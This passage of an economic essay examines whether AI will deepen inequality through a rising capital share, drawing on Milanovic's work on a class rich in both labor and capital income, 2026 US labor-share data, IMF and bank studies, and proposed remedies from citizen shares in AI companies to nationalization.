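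The 30 percent loss of value applies to chips. The buildings and power lines around them lose value more slowly, so the required return on a whole data center would be lower. But obsolescence matters long before any limit is reached. A machine that costs 100 must earn 33, of which 30 replaces its lost value and 3 is the owner's gain. Most official measures of the capital share include this replacement cost, so they can rise much faster than owners' net income.

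### The US labor share in 2026

US workers received 52.8 percent of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that this is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, by a different measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they are less than half. The two series are not comparable, so the difference between them does not mean that the share fell by three points in one quarter.

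Most of the decline in workers' share came too early for AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips 2026) shows the Bureau's series mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Even at the top of that range, the share had already lost about 7 of the 11 points it has lost since 2000. To explain the recent decline, Phillips points to workers' bargaining position, which has weakened greatly over the past five years.

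Figures for the second quarter of 2026 also fit poorly with a sudden replacement of workers by machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in September that unit labor costs rose at a rate of 1.2 percent that quarter, with hourly pay up 2.6 percent and productivity up 1.4 percent. The labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price, so if the share still fell, prices must have risen faster than labor costs. Crosby notes that corporate profits grew by 9 percent in the same quarter. AI may have contributed to those prices and profits, but the data do not show a jump in output per hour.

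In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) writes that the labor share was already falling rapidly and that spending on AI will make it fall faster, even if AI never does anyone's job. Money that goes into data centers is not available for housing or factories, and data centers employ very few people for the capital they use, so demand for labor falls. Krugman expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. This effect could weaken if the investment boom ended, unlike the effect of a change in what machines can do.

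Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, is less sure of the direction. In a speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and that there was even evidence of it adding jobs. He saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger ones. If competition made AI a cheap commodity, its benefits could spread widely, but if a few companies dominated, the benefits could go to their owners.

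Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. If income grows from 100 to 130 while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. But in the year to the second quarter of 2026, US workers received a smaller share of income and their real hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent.

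### Who receives capital income

The evidence for Milanovic's second premise is stronger. Using Luxembourg Income Study surveys from 2018 to 2023, he finds that on average 77 percent of households in advanced and middle-income countries receive less than $100 a year per person in cash from capital. The average gives more weight to larger countries. The share is 59 percent in the United States and about half even in Norway, South Korea and China, where ownership is most widespread. In Milanovic's 2025 figures, it is 64 percent in Germany, 79 percent in Britain and 87 percent in Greece.

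The median American receives $21.89 a year from capital. The top percentile averages about $122,000 a person, more than 5,000 times as much, and surveys seldom reach the very richest. Milanovic says that the Gini coefficient of capital income in rich countries is twice that of labor income. He cannot mean this literally, because he puts the labor Gini at 0.55 to 0.6, and twice that would exceed the maximum of 1. If 59 percent of people received nothing from capital and the rest received equal amounts, the capital Gini would be 0.59, already as high as the labor Gini. The actual amounts are extremely unequal, so the true figure is far higher.

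Concentrated capital income would not make total incomes more unequal if its owners were otherwise poor. Milanovic writes that investors are at the top of the income distribution "by definition", but this needs evidence. His study with Ranaldi provides it, since C_K was higher than C_L in both the Nordic countries and other rich countries.

The capital that gains from AI is probably even more concentrated than capital in general. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient at 0.75 for US wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an ordinary house does not become more productive because of AI. Many AI companies were built with private investment, in which small investors cannot easily take part, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has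 risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Krugman warns against treating owners as one class because he expects the shift toward capital to increase the power of a very small group.

Milanovic's main reservation about his conclusion is that AI might also raise capital incomes in the middle of the wealth distribution, in which case a rising capital share would not necessarily increase inequality. But the gains in the middle would have to be large. If the capital share rose from 20 to 30 percent of an unchanged total income, the Gini coefficient would stay the same only if the new capital income were as evenly spread as the wages it replaced. A household that earned $60,000 in wages would lose $7,500 a year. To replace that at a profit rate of 5 percent, it would need $150,000 of capital, in a country where most households now receive less than $100 a person from everything they own.

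## What AI would do to people rich in both, and the remedies proposed

The homoploutic class already owns the kind of capital that most households lack. In the United States, its capital income averages about $20,500 a person, or $82,000 for a household of four. Milanovic and Gilman argue that having income from both work and capital makes these households almost invulnerable. Unlike people who depend on only one of these, they can get through a bad year for shares on their salaries and the loss of a job on their investments. Milanovic had argued in 2025 that the class could keep its position even if large fortunes earned lower returns or its particular skills suddenly paid less.

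### How much protection the capital gives

Suppose this household of four also earns $300,000 from work, for a total of $382,000. It would lose 11 percent of its total income if its capital income fell by half, and 79 percent if it lost the salary. The salary therefore protects the household from a market fall much better than the capital protects it from unemployment. Capital income would have to rise by 37 percent to make up for even a 10 percent pay cut of $30,000.

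The household could also sell assets. At a return of 5 percent, $82,000 a year implies capital of $1.64 million, which would replace the lost salary for about five years. That would cover an ordinary period out of work, but it might not last for someone in what Milanovic calls the surplus population, the people whom AI would leave without work for years or for good. He includes people who would need five years or more to retrain.

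Unlike most shocks, AI could lower pay while raising profits, which would move the household's two incomes in opposite directions. If all wages fell by one percentage and all capital incomes rose by another, leaving the country's total income unchanged, the households that gained would be those with a larger share of income from capital than the country as a whole. This household would gain, because capital provides 21 percent of its income, compared with 4 or 5 percent of all income in surveys of rich countries. But AI may cut high salaries more than others, and a 5.5 percent pay cut would cancel the $16,400 the household would gain from a 20 percent rise in its capital income.

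### Two forecasts for the class

Milanovic sketches a society with a great deal of AI and four classes. The surplus population is at the bottom, living on permanent benefits. Next are service workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do, who earn low to moderate wages and constantly risk falling into the bottom class. The homoploutic class is third, and perhaps thousands of people with extraordinary wealth are at the top. Milanovic thinks the homoploutic class might gain members. Even if people in it own no shares in the new companies today, their incomes allow them to buy some.

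In the Noema essay, Milanovic and Gilman write that AI is "about to" test the class, because it could completely rearrange the relationship between capital and labor. The introduction to the Italian edition goes further, saying that the balance of the last forty years, in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income, is ending.

These forecasts seem to conflict, although Milanovic has said that the sketch was one basis for the essay. Both could come true for different people. A 55-year-old surgeon with $1.6 million can invest it in AI companies now. A 25-year-old graduate has no capital yet and would have to save it from a salary that AI may hold down. Current members of the class and their heirs could then do well while others found it harder to enter the class by saving.

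### What would raise or lower H10,10

H10,10 would miss much of this because it depends only on people's ranks by capital income and by labor income. If everyone's capital income doubled, nobody's rank would change. If members of the class grew richer by buying AI shares, the index would still count the same people. It rises when someone with a top salary enters the top tenth by capital income and displaces someone without a top salary, such as a retired landlord. It also rises when someone with a top capital income enters the top tenth by salary and displaces someone with little capital.

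Homoploutia falls when AI pushes owners of capital out of the top tenth by salary and people with less capital replace them. In a country of 100 people, suppose 3 are among both the ten best-paid and the ten richest in capital. If one of them, a lawyer, loses pay and an electrician with no savings takes the lawyer's place among the ten best-paid, H10,10 falls from 30 to 20 percent. The lawyer may still be rich from capital alone. If this happened to everyone rich in both, the country would be moving back toward classical capitalism, and the fall in homoploutia would not be a sign of greater equality.

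In 2025 Milanovic predicted that this elite would become "impregnable" once the homoploutic share of the top tenth reached roughly 80 to 90 percent. In the United States, H10,10 rose by about 13 percentage points between 1985 and 2018, and at that pace it would take about another 125 years to reach 80 percent.

The surveys may also miss AI fortunes because they leave out unrealized gains. Adding capital gains hardly changed the historical results, but that may not hold for gains from AI companies, many of which have stayed private and pay no dividends.

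### Smaller wage gaps and larger wealth gaps

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) used British survey data on 28,588 employees to study how AI would affect high earners through both their labor and capital income. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. The highest earners also had the most wealth and kept more of it in shares and similar assets.

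In their model, AI increases the number of tasks that capital can do. This reduces demand for labor, mostly in exposed jobs, while higher productivity raises wages in general. The supply of capital cannot fully keep up with demand, so the return on capital rises. In the first two versions, AI raises the capital share by an assumed 5.5 percentage points from 2014 to 2048, the same increase as in 1980–2014. In the third, firms choose how much AI to use, and the cost of adopting it falls by 80 percent. The Gini changes below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

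| Version of the model | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only replaces labor | −1.7 | +7.2 | +5.5 points | +10.6% |
| AI also makes some workers more productive | −0.2 | +7.2 | +5.5 points | +10.6% |
| Firms choose how much AI to use | −3.9 | +13.7 | +10.2 points | +20.7% |

In the first version, top earners' wages fall, but their extra capital income more than makes up for it. In the third, firms use more AI because replacing an expensive worker saves more money, so both effects are larger.

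This supports the idea that capital protects high earners, but the model leaves out the hardest case, a surplus population, because its workers can lose tasks and pay but never their jobs.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that Morgan Stanley's economists reached a similar conclusion about the United States. Median pay is $97,000 in the jobs most exposed to AI and $46,000 in the least exposed. The top fifth of earners own $49.8 trillion in shares and share funds, six times their labor income. The bank calculates that a portfolio gain of only 4 percent would offset a 1 percent fall in labor income for a household in this group.

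A one-year pay cut of 1 percent would cost only a sixth of 1 percent of such a portfolio. The bank's figure therefore makes sense if the cut is permanent and the household spends about 4 cents a year of each dollar it gains. On that basis, it would take a 40 percent rise in the portfolio to offset a 10 percent pay cut, close to the 37 percent rise in capital income for the household above.

However, the average for the top fifth includes billionaires, and households over 55 own 79 percent of the shares. So although the groups most exposed to AI also own the most shares, many younger people in exposed jobs must have high salaries but few shares.

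So far, top earners seem to have needed little protection. Lichtenberg also reports a study by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, which compared wages in 321 occupations, using data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for to measure exposure to AI. In the 11 most exposed occupations, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 than in the least exposed. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the study found no significant effect on the highest-paid quarter. Eleven occupations are a small sample, but this pattern is the opposite of the one in the IMF model, where wage gaps narrow.

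Experiments with AI suggested that weaker workers would gain most. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 15 percent overall, and by about 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. But higher productivity does not necessarily raise pay. If a beginner with the software can do the work of a veteran, the employer has less reason to pay for experience, and more people can compete for the job.

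### Spreading ownership

Milanovic has published two lists of remedies. In the first, *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies*, he proposes wider ownership of capital, higher taxes on the largest capital incomes, and bans on some kinds of speculation. In the second, from September 2026, he proposes a guaranteed income, shares in AI companies for every citizen, and nationalization.

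Wider ownership of capital weakens the second premise of Milanovic's argument, that capital income goes mainly to the rich. In the Gini formula, it lowers C_K, the concentration of capital income. Milanovic admits that past attempts achieved little. Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" in Britain mostly meant selling public housing. American employee share-ownership plans have also had little effect, though he cites the economist Isabel Sawhill's view that better tax incentives would have helped. AI would also expose a weakness in such plans, because workers whose savings are in their employer's shares can lose their job and their capital together, and people without jobs get no shares.

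Private pension funds have spread ownership further, but sometimes very thinly. *New capitalism III* (Milanovic 2025) presents Chile as the extreme case. Only 20 percent of Chilean households have no capital income, but another 79 percent get less than $100 per person a year from funded pensions. The remaining 1 percent receive practically all capital income.

Giving every citizen an equal stake in the leading AI companies would be more direct. In the earlier example, C_K is 0.8 and C_L, the concentration of labor income, is 0.4. Suppose AI profits raise the capital share from 20 to 30 percent and the labor share falls from 80 to 70 percent. If the existing owners received all the new profit, the Gini would rise from 0.48 to 0.52. For it to stay at 0.48, the stake would have to give citizens half of the new profit, divided equally.

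Milanovic's proposal would bar anyone from reselling these shares. Otherwise people who needed cash would sell them, and those with high salaries would be well placed to buy. But owners who cannot sell their shares can receive only dividends from them, and a growing company may pay none for years. Citizens could own half of a very valuable industry without having any extra money to spend. The plan would also not help countries without leading AI companies. Leigh warns that cheap AI threatens the service exports of India and the Philippines, which could lose wages without gaining any claim on the profits.

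### Taxing people who work for their money

A tax on capital income reduces what owners keep without changing who owns the capital. Milanovic sees plenty of room to raise it. He compares US marginal rates on labor income, which are 24 percent under $100,000 and 35 percent over $400,000, with a 15 percent rate on capital income at both levels. His comparison leaves out the 21 percent tax that corporations pay on profits before distributing them. Together the two taxes take about 33 percent of profits paid out as dividends, so the gap at the top is much smaller than it looks.

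The moral case for taxing the homoploutic class is harder to make than it was for the old rentiers. Its members studied hard and still work hard, and Milanovic expects them to feel they deserve their incomes and to "conveniently forget" the part that comes from capital. Other voters may agree, since a surgeon with a large portfolio is clearly not idle.

*New capitalism III* separates income from work and income from capital, even when one person receives both. Work takes effort, and part of every wage only compensates for that effort, while capital income takes almost none. A government could therefore raise the tax on a surgeon's dividends without denying that the surgeon deserves the salary. The surgeon could reply that the shares came from years of saving out of taxed pay. That reply is weaker for inherited shares, but nobody knows how much of the capital owned by people rich in both was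 inherited.

AI might also weaken this class's claim to deserve its high income. Bruenig (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, suggests that society accepts large income gaps as a reward for certain intellectual skills, and that AI may overturn this belief. If a machine had the same skills, a high salary would be harder to defend. But that salary would probably also fall, leaving the class more dependent on capital income, which does not require those skills.

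The main economic objection is that taxing capital discourages investment. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* warns that merely constraining the rich can leave less for everyone to share. Rockall and colleagues tested a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue paid out equally to all households. The wealth Gini fell by 3.7 points, but output fell by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. Because AI had raised output by 20.7 percent, the economy ended up about 12 percent smaller than before AI.

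Those losses came from a tax on all capital, including machines that had nothing to do with AI, which led firms to use less capital everywhere. A tax on the unusually high profits of a few dominant AI companies should do less damage, because investment that earned only a normal return would not be taxed. It would also raise less money, and tax authorities would have to decide what counts as a normal return.

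### A guaranteed income

A guaranteed income would support people who lose their work without changing who owns capital. Milanovic believes it could solve their economic problem but doubts that it would make them content. If the surplus population reached 15 or 20 percent of the labor force, he expects a permanent group of discontented people whom political operators could exploit. Inequality would still rise because the payments would be much lower than the wages they replaced. A comment published with his essay suggests spending public money on education, healthcare and the arts instead, which would give people work as well as income.

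The payments would also be small. In the IMF model, the 15 percent tax raised 5.6 percent of output, so each household's equal payment was only 5.6 percent of average output per household. Paying only people without work would allow much larger payments, but it would miss those who keep their jobs and lose their raises, which is closer to the outcome Krugman expects. Apollo estimates that 5.8 million US workers are already losing $28 billion a year in wage growth, about $4,800 each.

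### Nationalization and bans

If the state owned the AI companies, it could put their profits into a sovereign fund and pay every citizen an equal amount. Milanovic notes that this would distribute income much as citizen shares would, but it would also give the state control of the companies. He argues that AI companies compete so intensely, for such large gains, that none has the time or interest to consider possible catastrophes. The more dangerous people think AI is, the stronger he considers the case for state control.

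Its effect on inequality would depend on the price. If the state paid full market value, the owners would keep their wealth in another form, and citizens would gain only if profits turned out higher than investors had expected. Paying less would shift more money to citizens but might discourage investment in other industries. A government that slowed AI down for safety would have less profit to distribute. State ownership would also give officials the kind of power that Burnham expected managers to have.

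Milanovic's earlier list included a milder version, in which governments take stakes in companies whose technology they helped pay for. He regards this as similar to a tax and cites the US government's stake in Intel. A 10 percent stake entitles the public to 10 percent of any dividends and any rise in value, without full control or the cost of buying the whole company.

Bans on speculation have the weakest connection to AI. Milanovic has in mind activities such as some cryptocurrency trading, which he compares to lotteries that enrich a few people and impoverish many. He calls bans the most difficult and radical option and would use them only in extreme cases, partly because economists have no clear test of which activities are unproductive. Speculation mostly moves money from one trader to another, so a ban could stop some new fortunes but would not affect the profits of a company that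 replaces workers with AI.
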